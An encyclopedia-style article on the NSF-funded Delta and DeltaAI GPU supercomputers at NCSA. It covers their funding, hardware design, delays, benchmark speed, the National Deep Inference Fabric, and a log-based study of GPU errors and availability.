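# Delta and DeltaAI: the National Science Foundation's GPU supercomputers at the University of Illinois

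## Delta: design, funding and opening, 2020 to 2022

Delta and DeltaAI are connected supercomputers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), part of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Delta opened in 2022 and DeltaAI in November 2024. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for most of both machines, and researchers across the country can apply to use them for free. Both get most of their speed from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. GPUs were first made for drawing images, but they now do most of the computation in AI training and a good deal of it in scientific simulation.

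NCSA has provided supercomputers to American researchers since the 1980s. Its previous large NSF machine was Blue Waters, a $188 million system built by Cray that NCSA installed in 2012 and shut down in December 2021. Blue Waters had nearly 27,000 nodes, the individual servers in a cluster, each with its own processors, memory and network links. Only 4,228 of them had a GPU; the rest relied on ordinary processors (CPUs). NCSA ran Blue Waters for very large calculations spread across many nodes at once. Delta had a different purpose and a far smaller budget.

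### The award

NSF announced funding for Delta in June 2020. NSF's *Preparing for the future today* lists Delta as one of five new systems sharing $40 million, of which Delta received $10 million under award OAC 2005572. HPCwire's *NCSA Wades into Post-Blue Waters Era with Delta Supercomputer* (2020) compared Delta's funding with the $60 million for Frontera, the large NSF machine that had opened at the University of Texas the year before, and concluded that NSF systems would now mostly be modest in size.

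The award belonged to a category that NSF calls "capacity systems", which are meant to run many ordinary jobs rather than a few enormous ones. In its 2019 call for proposals, *Advanced Computing Systems & Services*, NSF capped each award in this category at $10 million, so Delta received the maximum. NSF wanted systems for jobs of one to a few thousand processor cores, including AI work, and expected at least 90% of each system to go to researchers nationally. It also set targets for reliability. About 96% of jobs were to finish without a restart caused by faulty hardware or system software, and planned and unplanned maintenance together were to take up no more than 5% of each month.

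The full cost to NSF is more than $10 million. Under the same rules, NSF would pay a separate supplement for running the system and supporting its users, worth up to 20% of the purchase price a year for up to five years. For a $10 million machine, that is up to $2 million a year, or $10 million over five years. Applicants with a very strong case could ask for a further 5% a year. NSF may have paid less than these limits. NCSA's announcement of the award describes the $10 million as money to "deploy and operate" Delta, but under NSF's rules it was probably for buying the machine.

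### Why Delta has several kinds of node

Delta opened with one model of CPU and three models of GPU, in five kinds of node, whereas Blue Waters had used one model of each. Brett Bode, an assistant director at NCSA and one of the project's leaders, explained the choice to The Next Platform, a trade publication, in April 2022. He expected the average job on Delta to need one node or less. When a machine runs many small, dissimilar jobs, the goal is to run as many as possible at the same time, and a job that occupies an expensive GPU it hardly uses keeps another job waiting. NCSA therefore split its budget among types of node in the proportions it thought its users would need.

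The most powerful of the original GPUs, the NVIDIA A100, is fast across the whole range of number formats, so it handles both scientific simulations and AI training well. Most simulations store each number in 64 bits because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI training tolerates less precise numbers and usually runs in 16 bits, or half precision, which lets a chip do more operations per second and move less data for each one.

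The NVIDIA A40 is a weaker GPU of the same generation and costs much less. Bode said that NCSA expected a large amount of machine learning, some of which would not need an A100, and that buying A40s let more of those jobs run at once. Unlike the A100, the A40 also has hardware support for ray tracing, a way of rendering realistic images. GPU memory, the fast memory attached to the chip, limits how large a model a GPU can hold. The A40 has 48 gigabytes of it, compared with the A100's 40, but of a slower type. The A40s in a node also lack NVLink, the fast direct connection between the A100s in a node.

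One node holds eight AMD MI100 GPUs. AMD's newer GPUs were about to power Frontier, the very large machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Bode thought some researchers would want to find out how much work it took to move their NVIDIA code to AMD hardware. He did not present the MI100 as a rival to the A100. The CPU-only nodes keep work that needs no GPU off the GPU nodes. They also suited the project's aim of getting more researchers to learn to use GPUs. Bill Gropp, then NCSA's director and the head of the Delta project, told HPCwire that he would judge Delta partly on this. Many groups had held back because not all programs are easy to convert.

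NCSA also chose its servers to suit the mixture of node types. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which had taken over Cray in 2019, sold an integrated supercomputer design named Shasta, but at the time Shasta allowed fewer types of node. NCSA chose HPE's more conventional Apollo servers, which Bode said gave more computing for the dollar. NCSA had planned to use Intel CPUs but switched to AMD when Intel's manufacturing problems threatened a long delay. It had also proposed an InfiniBand network at 100 gigabits per second, but HPE then made enough progress in adapting Slingshot, Cray's network for connecting nodes, to its own servers that NCSA could have a 200-gigabit Slingshot network for roughly the same money.

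This design is less suited to very large single jobs. Each node has one network connection, which all its GPUs share, so a program that spreads over many nodes spends more of its time waiting for data. Bode called this "probably an acceptable trade-off" given the jobs he expected. The mix of GPUs also limits large jobs, because when a job runs in step across different GPUs, the faster ones must wait for the slower ones. Delta opened with 840 NVIDIA GPUs, but the largest uniform group was 440 A100s, and 40 of those were in nodes of a different design. This hardly matters to a researcher who needs four GPUs, but for training one model on the whole machine, Delta is effectively a good deal smaller than its total suggests.

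### Configuration and storage

The original configuration below comes from The Next Platform and NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*. Every CPU in it is a 64-core AMD EPYC 7763.

| Type of node | Nodes | GPUs per node | Memory per GPU | CPUs per node | Main memory | Local disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU only | 124 or 132 | none | n/a | 2 | 256 GB | 0.8 TB |
| Four-way A100 | 100 | 4 | 40 GB | 1 | 256 GB | 1.6 TB |
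| Four-way A40 | 100 | 4 | 48 GB | 1 | 256 GB | 1.6 TB |
| Eight-way A100 | 5 (now 6) | 8 | 40 GB | 2 | 2 TB | 1.6 TB |
| Eight-way MI100 | 1 | 8 | 32 GB | 2 | 2 TB | 1.6 TB |

NCSA's pages disagree on two of these counts, one of which is the number of eight-way A100 nodes. Delta opened with five. NCSA's *Delta Now Fully Operational* (October 2022) gives a total of 840 NVIDIA GPUs. The four-way nodes hold 400 A100s and 400 A40s, which leaves 40 A100s for the eight-way nodes. Eight AMD GPUs bring the total to 848, the figure in NCSA's *Get Ready for Delta* (2022). NCSA's current documentation, *System Architecture*, lists six eight-way A100 nodes, so NCSA seems to have added one later.

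Sources disagree on the number of CPU-only nodes. The Next Platform reported 124 in April 2022, and NCSA's hardware page gives the same number. The October 2022 notice and the current documentation both list 132. NCSA may have added eight nodes between April and October and never corrected the hardware page, although it has since updated that page to include the eight nodes with newer NVIDIA H200 GPUs that it bought later.

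A job that uses Delta's A100s must take at least one whole GPU. The Next Platform mentioned that researchers would be able to divide an A100 into as many as seven parts, but according to NCSA this feature is switched off on Delta. Jobs can share a node, so a user who needs one GPU does not have to occupy four.

All the nodes also share a storage system that runs Lustre, a file system that spreads data over many storage devices so that hundreds of nodes can read and write at once. The original plan was for nearly 10 petabytes, including 3 petabytes of flash memory, and NCSA installed close to that. The documentation now lists 6.0 petabytes of usable space on ordinary disks, with a combined speed of about 60 gigabytes per second, and 3.5 petabytes on flash, at about 800 gigabytes per second. Lustre places a file of up to 16 megabytes on a single storage target (its unit of storage) and splits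 anything over 4 gigabytes across 12 targets on disk or 48 on flash. NCSA keeps no backups of this working space.

NCSA planned an additional file system that would let programs run faster without changes to their code, but did not deliver it on schedule. It would keep the usual commands but loosen the rules of POSIX, the standard for file behaviour that most scientific programs are written for. Under POSIX, data that one process writes must be visible at once to every other process. Enforcing that rule across hundreds of nodes slows everything down, and Gropp told HPCwire that some centres quietly turn it off. Greg Bauer, another of the project's leaders, cited research by the University of Illinois and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory which found that many programs do not need the strict version. *Delta* (2024), a description of the machine by ACCESS, the NSF programme through which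 researchers apply for time, listed the file system as not yet implemented in September 2024, and NCSA's current documentation still does.

### Speed, and the comparison with Blue Waters

Supercomputer speed is usually measured in petaflop/s, or million billion arithmetic operations a second, and depends on the number format. Timothy Prickett Morgan of The Next Platform estimated in July 2023 that Delta had a theoretical peak of 6 petaflop/s at 64 bits and 131 petaflop/s at 16 bits (half precision). Blue Waters had a peak of about 13 petaflop/s at 64 bits, and Prickett Morgan used the same figure for half precision because the machine's older chips had no faster arithmetic for 16-bit numbers. On these estimates, Delta had less than half of Blue Waters' peak speed at 64 bits and about ten times its peak speed at half precision, at roughly a nineteenth of the price.

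The half-precision estimate looks low. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 teraflop/s (thousandths of a petaflop/s) in that format, so Delta's 440 A100s come to about 137 petaflop/s without counting the A40s. In 2020, Gropp had forecast that Delta would be comparable to Blue Waters on many applications and faster on machine learning. The peak figures support his forecast for machine learning. They don't show how the two machines compare on other applications, because real programs seldom get near a machine's peak and may use a newer chip better or worse than an old one.

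There is one public measurement. TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, uses a test named Linpack, in which the machine solves a huge system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Delta managed 3.81 petaflop/s, or 47% of a listed peak of 8.05. That put it 141st in November 2022, and it had slipped to 227th by June 2024 as newer machines joined the list. (Prickett Morgan wrote in 2023 that NCSA had stayed out of the ranking since Blue Waters, which was wrong by then.)

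The test used only part of Delta, leaving out the A40, CPU-only and eight-way nodes. The TOP500 entry lists 49,600 cores, which exactly matches the total for the 100 four-way A100 nodes. Each of those nodes has 64 CPU cores and four GPUs with 108 processing units apiece, which makes 496.

The TOP500 peak for part of the machine is 8.05 petaflop/s, while Prickett Morgan gave 6 for the whole, because the two figures are based on different circuits. An A100 has general-purpose units that reach 9.7 teraflop/s at 64 bits, and separate units for multiplying matrices that reach 19.5. The TOP500 peak is based on the matrix units, which suit Linpack very well. Prickett Morgan used the general-purpose units, on which most simulation codes depend, so his figure is fairer for a scientist with an ordinary simulation. Neither figure has much bearing on AI training. Gropp told HPCwire of Linpack, "I don't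 think it reflects computational science applications, but everyone expects it."

### Delays and opening

In June 2020 Gropp hoped to sign contracts with suppliers by the autumn and begin installation by the middle of 2021. The award required a finished, accepted system by late 2021. Gropp also said in June 2020 that NCSA had no plans to retire Blue Waters, but NCSA closed it in December 2021 to make room for Delta and installed Delta's hardware the same month.

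Network problems then delayed Delta's opening. Delta was among the first systems outside the Shasta line to use Slingshot. Component shortages had delayed delivery so long that the Slingshot software was out of date when the machine reached Illinois. Bode added that former Cray engineers, who knew the network well, tended to support Shasta customers, while a less experienced group at HPE supported Delta. In mid-March 2022 NCSA staff were still installing software and testing. By 25 April they had fixed the network problems and were bringing in the first users. Most accounts date Delta's launch to that month.

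Delta reached full production in autumn 2022. An external panel for NSF reviewed the system's readiness, approved it, and cleared the release of the purchase and operating funds. NCSA announced the result on 3 October 2022, most of a year after the original deadline. Neither Blue Waters nor Delta had been in full service for the preceding nine months, although early users had been using Delta since the spring.

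Delta's TOP500 entry lists its network as Slingshot 10, in which each node's adapter runs at 100 gigabits per second even though the switches can handle 200. NCSA later upgraded Delta to Slingshot 11, whose adapters run at the full 200. This eased the limit on large jobs that Bode had described, but the GPUs in a node still share a single link.

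## DeltaAI: funding, hardware and opening, 2023 to 2025

NCSA planned for Delta to run a mix of simulation and AI, but demand for AI work grew much faster than expected. Large language models also needed more GPU memory than Delta's A100s had. Bill Gropp gave both reasons for building a second machine in an interview for AIwire's *DeltaAI Unveiled* (2024). DeltaAI shares Delta's network and storage but has a much simpler design, with one type of node and one model of GPU.

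### Funding

Public accounts put NSF's spending on DeltaAI at $10 million, nearly $25 million or nearly $30 million, depending on what they include. In July 2023, NCSA announced a $10 million award (OAC 2320345) to "deploy" the machine. A year later, NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* put the 2023 funding at nearly $25 million to "deploy and operate" it. The $10 million is probably the price of the hardware, and the figure of nearly $25 million probably adds operating costs.

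That explanation does not quite fit the limits on operating money in the 2019 call for proposals that led to Delta. Those limits would have allowed at most $12.5 million over five years for a $10 million machine, bringing the total to $22.5 million. NSF may have given DeltaAI more generous terms.

In June 2024 NSF added two supplements of $4.9 million, one for each machine. DeltaAI's supplement brings its total to the "nearly $30 million" that NCSA reported when the system opened.

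NSF paid for only part of DeltaAI. Illinois Computes, a university programme that provides computing to researchers at Illinois, supplied 20 of the nodes. NCSA also lists the State of Illinois as a funder but gives no amount, so the full cost is probably more than $30 million.

NCSA said Delta's supplement would buy nodes for AI models that need more than a terabyte of GPU memory. Delta now has eight nodes with eight NVIDIA H200s each. The H200 is a later version of the H100, the GPU in DeltaAI, and has 141 gigabytes of memory, so each node has 1,128 gigabytes. The supplement almost certainly paid for these nodes. NCSA expected the other supplement to expand DeltaAI by nearly 50%.

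### From 300 GPUs to 608

The 2023 award described a machine with "more than 300" NVIDIA GPUs. The Next Platform guessed that NCSA would buy 38 conventional servers with eight H100s each, or 304 in all, and NCSA said it would use hardware similar to Delta's. Later that year, NCSA announced it had chosen NVIDIA's GH200 superchip, a module that combines a CPU and an H100. The nodes are HPE Cray EX models. NCSA had decided against this integrated product line, formerly named Shasta, when it chose Delta's hardware.

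DeltaAI became fully operational on 15 November 2024, according to AIwire, which described it as having 320 GPUs. The machine soon grew to 456 GPUs, based on the 114 four-GPU nodes listed in ACCESS's *NCSA DeltaAI*. After interviewing Gropp in February 2025, Gill (2025) reported in *NCSA's DeltaAI Supercomputer is Up and Running* a speed of about 900 petaflop/s at half precision, which also fits that size. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* now lists 152 nodes and 608 GPUs.

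| Date | Nodes | GPUs | Reported half-precision speed (petaflop/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (plan) | not stated | over 300 | over 600 | NSF award, quoted by The Next Platform |
| November 2024 | 80 | 320 | 633 | AIwire |
| Early 2025 | 114 | 456 | about 900 | ACCESS and Gill |
| By June 2025 | 152 | 608 | not stated | NCSA and TOP500 |

The date in the last row comes from the core count in DeltaAI's TOP500 entry. Each superchip has 72 CPU cores and 132 GPU processing units, or 204 in total. The June 2025 entry lists 124,032 cores, which is the total for 608 superchips.

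The supplement does not fully explain this growth. NCSA had expected an increase of nearly 50%, but NSF funded 132 of the final 152 nodes, 65% more than the 80 implied by AIwire's figures. NCSA labels the 132 nodes "NSF/NAIRR", referring to the National AI Research Resource, a federal project to give researchers computing, data and models. The NAIRR pilot began in January 2024. Money connected with the pilot may have paid for some of the extra nodes, or AIwire's count may have been out of date when the machine opened.

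DeltaAI fills three racks, compared with about 20 for Delta and 288 for Blue Waters. Gropp called it "embarrassingly small" in an interview with Gill. When he checked both machines during the interview, every GPU on Delta was busy, but DeltaAI still had some idle nodes, which he said was common on a new system. ACCESS lists 14 November 2029 as the end of DeltaAI's service, five years after it became fully operational.

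### How the superchip works

In most GPU servers, including Delta's, the CPU and GPU are separate parts with separate memories. The CPU prepares data in its own memory and sends it to the GPU over a general-purpose connection called PCI Express. That connection is much slower than the GPU's own memory, so a program that moves data back and forth often leaves the GPU idle.

A GH200 superchip puts a CPU and a GPU on one module. The Grace CPU has 72 cores and 120 gigabytes of memory, and the H100 GPU has 96 gigabytes of faster memory. NVIDIA rates the direct link between them at 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, or about 14 times the speed of the connection to each A100 on Delta. Each processor can also read the other's memory directly, so a program that runs out of GPU memory can keep some data in CPU memory and still reach it fairly quickly, though not as quickly as data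 in GPU memory.

Each node has four superchips, with a total of 288 CPU cores, 480 gigabytes of CPU memory and 384 gigabytes of GPU memory. NVLink connects every GPU in the node directly to the other three. NCSA reserves 10 to 15% of the CPU memory for the operating system.

Each superchip also has its own 200-gigabit connection to the Slingshot network, whereas all the GPUs in a Delta node share one. A GPU on DeltaAI therefore has four times the network capacity of one in Delta's four-GPU nodes, which removes much of the limit on large jobs that NCSA had accepted in Delta's design. The nodes are also identical, so a large job doesn't have to wait for slower GPUs. According to *DeltaAI: A National Resource for AI/ML Research* (2025), a conference paper on the machine, a job can scale up to every node in the system. A small job can use a single superchip.

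### Software for Arm processors

DeltaAI's Grace CPUs belong to the Arm family of processors, while Delta's AMD CPUs belong to the x86 family. A compiled program contains instructions for only one family, so a program compiled on Delta will not run on DeltaAI, even though the two machines share file systems.

Researchers who have a program's source code can usually recompile it for Arm. This is often easy, but some older scientific programs contain sections written specifically for x86. People who rely on ready-made packages need an Arm version of each one, and must keep separate Python environments and containers (bundles of a program with everything it needs to run) for Delta and DeltaAI. Commercial software cannot run on DeltaAI unless the vendor releases an Arm version.

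GPU code needs fewer changes, because nearly all of Delta's GPUs are also NVIDIA models. PyTorch, the library that most AI researchers use, is available for Arm, and Gropp told Gill that NVIDIA's software runs it very well. The change of processor is therefore a bigger obstacle for groups that use old simulation codes or commercial packages than for groups that train models in PyTorch.

### Fitting a large model into memory

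Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In a common method, each parameter (one of the numbers that the model learns) needs about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, in half precision
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how to change the parameter to reduce the model's error
- 12 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that the training algorithm keeps

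A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.12 terabytes of memory. It also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of each calculation. The amount depends on the length and number of texts processed at once.

Without activations, the model would exactly fill 28 of Delta's 40-gigabyte A100s, or seven four-way nodes. On DeltaAI it would fit on 12 superchips, or three nodes, with 32 gigabytes to spare. It would also fit on one of Delta's H200 nodes, but with only 8 gigabytes left across the eight GPUs. Real training runs would need more GPUs in each case, or some way of saving memory, such as moving the 12 bytes per parameter of copies and averages into CPU memory. That would leave 280 gigabytes on the GPUs. It is more practical on DeltaAI than on Delta because each superchip has a direct link between its CPU and GPU.

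Running a trained model takes only about 2 bytes of memory per parameter, plus working space. The same 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes, which fits on two superchips. One DeltaAI node could hold a model of up to about 190 billion parameters, and one H200 node could hold a model of about 560 billion. Volodymyr Kindratenko, one of the leaders of the DeltaAI project, said in 2024 that the system would let researchers "routinely work with models with hundreds of billions of parameters". Running and examining models of that size takes only a few nodes. Training a 200-billion-parameter model would take at least 34 superchips, not counting the memory needed for activations.

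### Advertised and measured speed

Under the 2023 award, DeltaAI was to deliver over 600 petaflop/s at half precision from just over 300 GPUs, or about 2 petaflop/s each. The Next Platform worked out that this matches NVIDIA's rating for the H100 with a feature called sparsity. If at least two of every four neighbouring values in a matrix are zero, the GPU can skip them, and NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as performed. Ordinary training does not produce matrices with this pattern, so it gains nothing from the feature. Without sparsity, NVIDIA's rating is 989 teraflop/s, about half as much.

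The same applies to the 633 petaflop/s that AIwire reported and the 900 that Gill reported. The planned machine's peak for ordinary training was about 300 petaflop/s. The finished machine reaches about 600 without sparsity only because it has twice as many GPUs as planned.

This growth also explains why NCSA's comparisons with Delta changed. In 2023 it said DeltaAI would provide about double Delta's performance, but at the opening it said DeltaAI would quadruple its capacity for AI. By NVIDIA's ratings without sparsity, the 608 superchips have 4.4 times the half-precision speed of Delta's original A100s, or about three times that of its A100s and A40s combined.

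DeltaAI reached 18.08 petaflop/s on Linpack, the 64-bit test that TOP500 uses for its ranking. That score is 54% of the system's listed peak and nearly five times Delta's score, although Delta's test covered only its 100 four-way A100 nodes. TOP500 lists DeltaAI's power use during the test as 372 kilowatts, which gives an efficiency of about 49 billion operations a second per watt. The efficiency figure is approximate because the power measurement was level 1, the least strict of three levels.

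DeltaAI ranked 89th on the TOP500 list in June 2025, 100th that November and 119th in June 2026, with the same score each time. It probably did not fall much further in November 2026, because TOP500 reported only 27 new systems on that list, the fewest ever.

### Comparison with frontier training

DeltaAI is large for an academic machine but small beside the systems that train leading commercial models. Training usually runs well below a GPU's rated speed, which is 989 teraflop/s for each of DeltaAI's 608 GPUs. At an assumed 40% of that speed, all of them together would do about 2.4 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take the whole machine about 13 years.

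Leading AI companies seldom disclose how much computing they use, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many took considerably less, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26. Training a model with 10^25 operations would still take all of DeltaAI about 16 months.

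DeltaAI suits researchers who adapt and study large models better than those who want to build one from scratch. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes at a time. Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, a modest amount of text by current standards, would therefore take about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. This would take four weeks on all of DeltaAI, or nearly four years on 12 superchips, just enough to hold the model. Adapting an existing model of that size with a billion tokens of new text would take those 12 superchips about a day, if the activations could be made to fit in memory.

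### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project planned for DeltaAI, gives researchers remote access to the internal calculations of large models, so they can study the models without having their own GPUs. By June 2024, NSF had awarded Northeastern University $9 million to build NDIF.

A commercial chatbot normally returns only its answer. To learn how a model reached an answer, researchers need to see the values it computes along the way, and often to change them and observe the effect. They can do this with models whose parameters are public, but the largest of these need more GPU memory than most university groups have. NDIF keeps these large models loaded on shared GPUs.

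A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer using NNsight, a free library from the NDIF team that works with PyTorch. The program specifies a text for the model to process and the points in the calculation to inspect or alter. It might save the output of the twentieth layer or set some of that layer's values to zero. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF's server, which runs the model, applies each instruction when the calculation reaches that point, and returns the requested values. Many people can use the same loaded copy of a model without downloading it.

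NDIF now offers this access free for research. The award also pays for training, including online courses and workshops. According to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards, the team is developing this training with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

It is less clear how much NDIF uses DeltaAI. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, published before the machine opened, said that DeltaAI would play a "pivotal role". However, NDIF credits its computing capacity to Delta. That credit may be out of date, since the page has a 2023 copyright notice, or NDIF may be using "Delta" to mean both machines.

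## Use, failures and availability in the operating logs, 2022 to 2025

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public record of how Delta and DeltaAI work in practice, and it draws on the machines' own logs. It covers Delta's 448 A100s over 895 days, from October 2022 to March 2025, and DeltaAI's 608 H100s over 146 days, from October 2024 to March 2025. The total is 11.7 million GPU-hours, counted whether or not the GPUs were working. Brett Bode and Greg Bauer of NCSA are among the paper's authors. The study uses the name Delta for both machines and leaves out the A40s.

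The team took error messages from each node's system log and the start, end and outcome of each job from the scheduler. It also used a reading of each GPU's activity every minute. A faulty GPU can log the same message thousands of times, so the team counted a run of identical messages as one error if each came within five seconds of the one before. It attributed a job's failure to a GPU error if the error appeared in the preceding 20 seconds. This rule can't distinguish an error that stopped a program from one caused by a bug in the program.

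### How researchers used the GPUs

Researchers submitted 1,420,278 jobs to these GPUs. About 74% of the jobs used one GPU, and only 2% used five or more. Bode had predicted in 2022 that the average job would need one node or less, and 98% of jobs used no more GPUs than a four-way node holds. The few larger jobs took a much bigger share of the time, as the job counts and GPU-hours from Cui and colleagues show:

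| GPUs in job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU-hours | Machine learning, as share of those hours | Jobs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1% | 30% | 25% | 12% |
| 2 to 4 | 23.8% | 41% | 23% | 12% |
| 5 to 8 | 1.0% | 6% | 47% | 32% |
| 9 to 32 | 0.9% | 13% | 27% | 23% |
| 33 to 64 | 0.1% | 3% | 42% | 44% |
| 65 to 128 | 0.06% | 5% | 3% | 49% |
| 129 or more | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0% | 9% |

Jobs of up to four GPUs used 71% of the GPU-hours. Machine learning used about 25%, but this is a rough estimate because privacy rules kept the team from reading users' scripts. The team instead classified jobs by their names (containing "train" or "model", for example) and the software they loaded, so a training job with an uninformative name could easily be misclassified.

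The projects' research fields suggest that AI plays a larger role on the H100s than on the A100s. AI made up 18% on the A100s and 29% on the H100s, while computer science made up 30% and 33%. Biophysics made up 5% on the A100s and 2% on the H100s, and materials engineering made up 4% and 1%. DeltaAI's purpose explains much of the difference, and the work of moving older simulation codes to its Arm processors may explain some of the rest.

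Average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, but many of the idle GPUs were not free for other users. Jobs held GPUs for 8.6 million GPU-hours, or 73% of the total, while GPUs were active for only about 49% of the total. If the two measures are comparable, jobs left their GPUs idle for about a third of the time they held them. This can happen when a GPU waits for a CPU to prepare data, or when a user requests more GPUs than the program needs.

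### What failed

About 13% of jobs failed. Cui and colleagues linked 3,359 of these failures to GPU errors, which is less than 2% of the failed jobs and 0.24% of all jobs. The failure rate from GPU errors alone was well below the 4% limit on restarts in NSF's target for Delta, but the study did not measure network or storage failures.

Larger jobs failed more often, with the failure rate reaching 49% for those on 65 to 128 GPUs. Cui and colleagues think this shows that programs lack good ways to recover from errors. But few failures coincided with a GPU error, so bugs and mistakes in setting up large jobs are probably a bigger cause.

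| Type of error | A100s, 895 days | H100s, 146 days | Jobs affected | Affected jobs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory management unit | 8,863 | 1,737 | 3,669 | 3,299 |
| GPU system processor | 3,857 | 3 | 31 | 31 |
| NVLink | 1,922 | 0 | 80 | 43 |
| Connection to power management | 77 | 0 | 41 | 40 |
| GPU lost from the system bus | 10 | 0 | not stated | not stated |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 34 | 24 | up to 20 | all |

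The most common errors came from the memory management unit, which translates the addresses in a program into physical locations in GPU memory. These errors can result from a hardware or driver fault, or from a bug that makes a program request an invalid address. The study excluded two other types of error because users' programs usually cause them, but it kept this one. Apart from memory management errors, GPU errors preceded at most 134 job failures, or about one in every 10,600 jobs.

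The A100s' main hardware weakness was the GPU system processor, a small processor on the GPU that takes over some of the driver's work from the CPU. When it stops responding, the GPU is usually unusable until staff reset it or reboot the node. NCSA's engineers noticed that the processor often stopped responding during demanding machine-learning benchmarks. Amazon's cloud division advises customers who value stability over speed to turn it off.

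Only 31 jobs encountered any of the 3,857 system-processor errors. Many of these errors were probably repeats from GPUs that had already stopped working, because a message that recurs after more than five seconds counts as a new error. NVLink errors were less serious, and NCSA's engineers considered most of them harmless. A job can continue if it isn't using the affected link.

DeltaAI's H100s had almost none of these hardware problems. At the A100s' rate, they would have logged about 850 system-processor errors and 425 NVLink errors in 146 days, so the improvement is too large to be chance. Cui and colleagues credit newer drivers and the closer integration of CPU and GPU in the GH200 superchip. They also suspect that NVIDIA changed how the driver logs NVLink errors. Comparing both GPUs over the same five months would be fairer, because the A100 record goes back to 2022 and includes older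 drivers.

### Memory errors on DeltaAI

Memory was the H100s' weak point. Both GPU models store extra check bits with their data so the hardware can correct one wrong bit in a word and detect two. The driver treats an error as uncorrectable if two bits are wrong or if single-bit errors recur in the same place.

With the A100's generation, NVIDIA introduced several ways to limit the damage from memory errors. In error containment, the driver stops the programs that use the faulty address so that bad data does not spread to others. The driver can also mark the surrounding page of memory as off limits without restarting the GPU. Row remapping is a lasting repair in which the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare, but only at its next reset. If containment or remapping fails, the GPU may need a reset before it can do more work.

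In one incident, a user's job started on a DeltaAI node on 5 November 2024. Nearly 23 hours later, at 2:08 the next morning, a double-bit error occurred in a GPU's memory, and the job failed 11 seconds later. The node had to drain (finish its other jobs without accepting new ones) and then reset to complete the row remapping. It accepted its next job at 21:39, more than 19 hours after the error. Five days later, another uncorrectable error on the same node ended another job, but this time the node rebooted in just over two minutes.

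Cui and colleagues found that the recovery features kept the GPU usable after 92% of uncorrectable memory errors on the H100s. Every job recorded as encountering such an error still failed.

The study's best-known result is that H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s. The mean time between errors (MTBE), which is operating hours divided by the number of errors, was 88,768 hours per H100 and 283,271 per A100. Most of the difference comes from the amount of memory, since an H100 has 2.4 times as much as an A100. Per gigabyte, the H100's error rate was only about a third higher.

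These figures are based on 24 errors on the H100s and 34 on the A100s. If the errors were independent, the true ratio per GPU could be from about 1.9 to 5.4, and the difference per gigabyte could be due to chance. That range is probably too narrow, because one defective GPU can produce several errors, as the two incidents on one node suggest.

The H100 data also come from the machine's first months, when electronics tend to fail more often. During Delta's testing period, its A100s together had a critical error every 0.15 hours, compared with one every 1.4 hours in regular service. The main A100 figures exclude the testing period, but the H100 record begins before DeltaAI became fully operational. The study counts 608 H100s throughout, although ACCESS listed 456 in early 2025. If there were 456 for the whole period, the error rate per GPU was a third higher than reported.

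*Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026), based on a year of data from the Frontier supercomputer, argues for measuring failures per hour of use instead of per hour of elapsed time. Adjusting for the H100s' lower utilisation would increase the gap from 3.2 to about 4 times, but this makes sense only if memory errors depend on how busy a GPU is.

Cui and colleagues also argue that NVIDIA's recovery features have not kept up with the growth in memory, because the H100 has 512 spare rows, the same number as the A100. Eight remappings failed on the H100s and none on the A100s. However, all 608 H100s together logged only 16 successful remappings, so probably none of them used up its 512 spare rows in normal service. A few defective GPUs more likely explain the failures. NCSA replaced two H100s because of memory errors and failed remappings.

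### Downtime and availability

Availability is the share of time a node can accept work. Cui and colleagues calculated it as MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR), where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to repair:

- A100 nodes: 154 / (154 + 0.88) = 99.4%
- H100 nodes: 292 / (292 + 2.2) = 99.3%

All times are in hours. GPU errors caused nine or ten minutes of downtime per node per day. That is well within NSF's 5% limit on maintenance, but the figures exclude downtime from other causes.

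The team used the time between logged errors as the time to failure, which treats every error as a node failure, and described this assumption as conservative. It greatly affects the results because memory management errors make up 60% of the A100 total and 95% of the H100 total, and many of them come from users' code. Excluding memory management errors raises the time between errors to about 380 hours for an A100 node and 6,300 for an H100 node. If repair times stayed the same, availability would be 99.8% and 99.97%. The true figures probably lie between the two sets of estimates, since some memory management errors come from faulty hardware.

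The study's figure for lost time also suggests that the availabilities of 99.4% and 99.3% are too low. If all 16,642 logged errors had put a node out of service for the average repair time, the machines would have lost about 17,000 node-hours. Cui and colleagues report a loss of 5,700 node-hours, which implies an availability of about 99.8%.

The 5,700 figure may be out of date. It also appears in the team's draft of March 2025, which included the A40s and covered a different period, starting during Delta's testing in 2022. Many other figures changed between the two versions, so figures from the two should not be mixed. For example, the draft counted 38,905 memory errors that the GPU failed to contain, 99% of them from a single GPU, while the final version counts 11 on the A100s. Only the draft reports that NCSA's staff had not seen a GPU error bring down the whole system.

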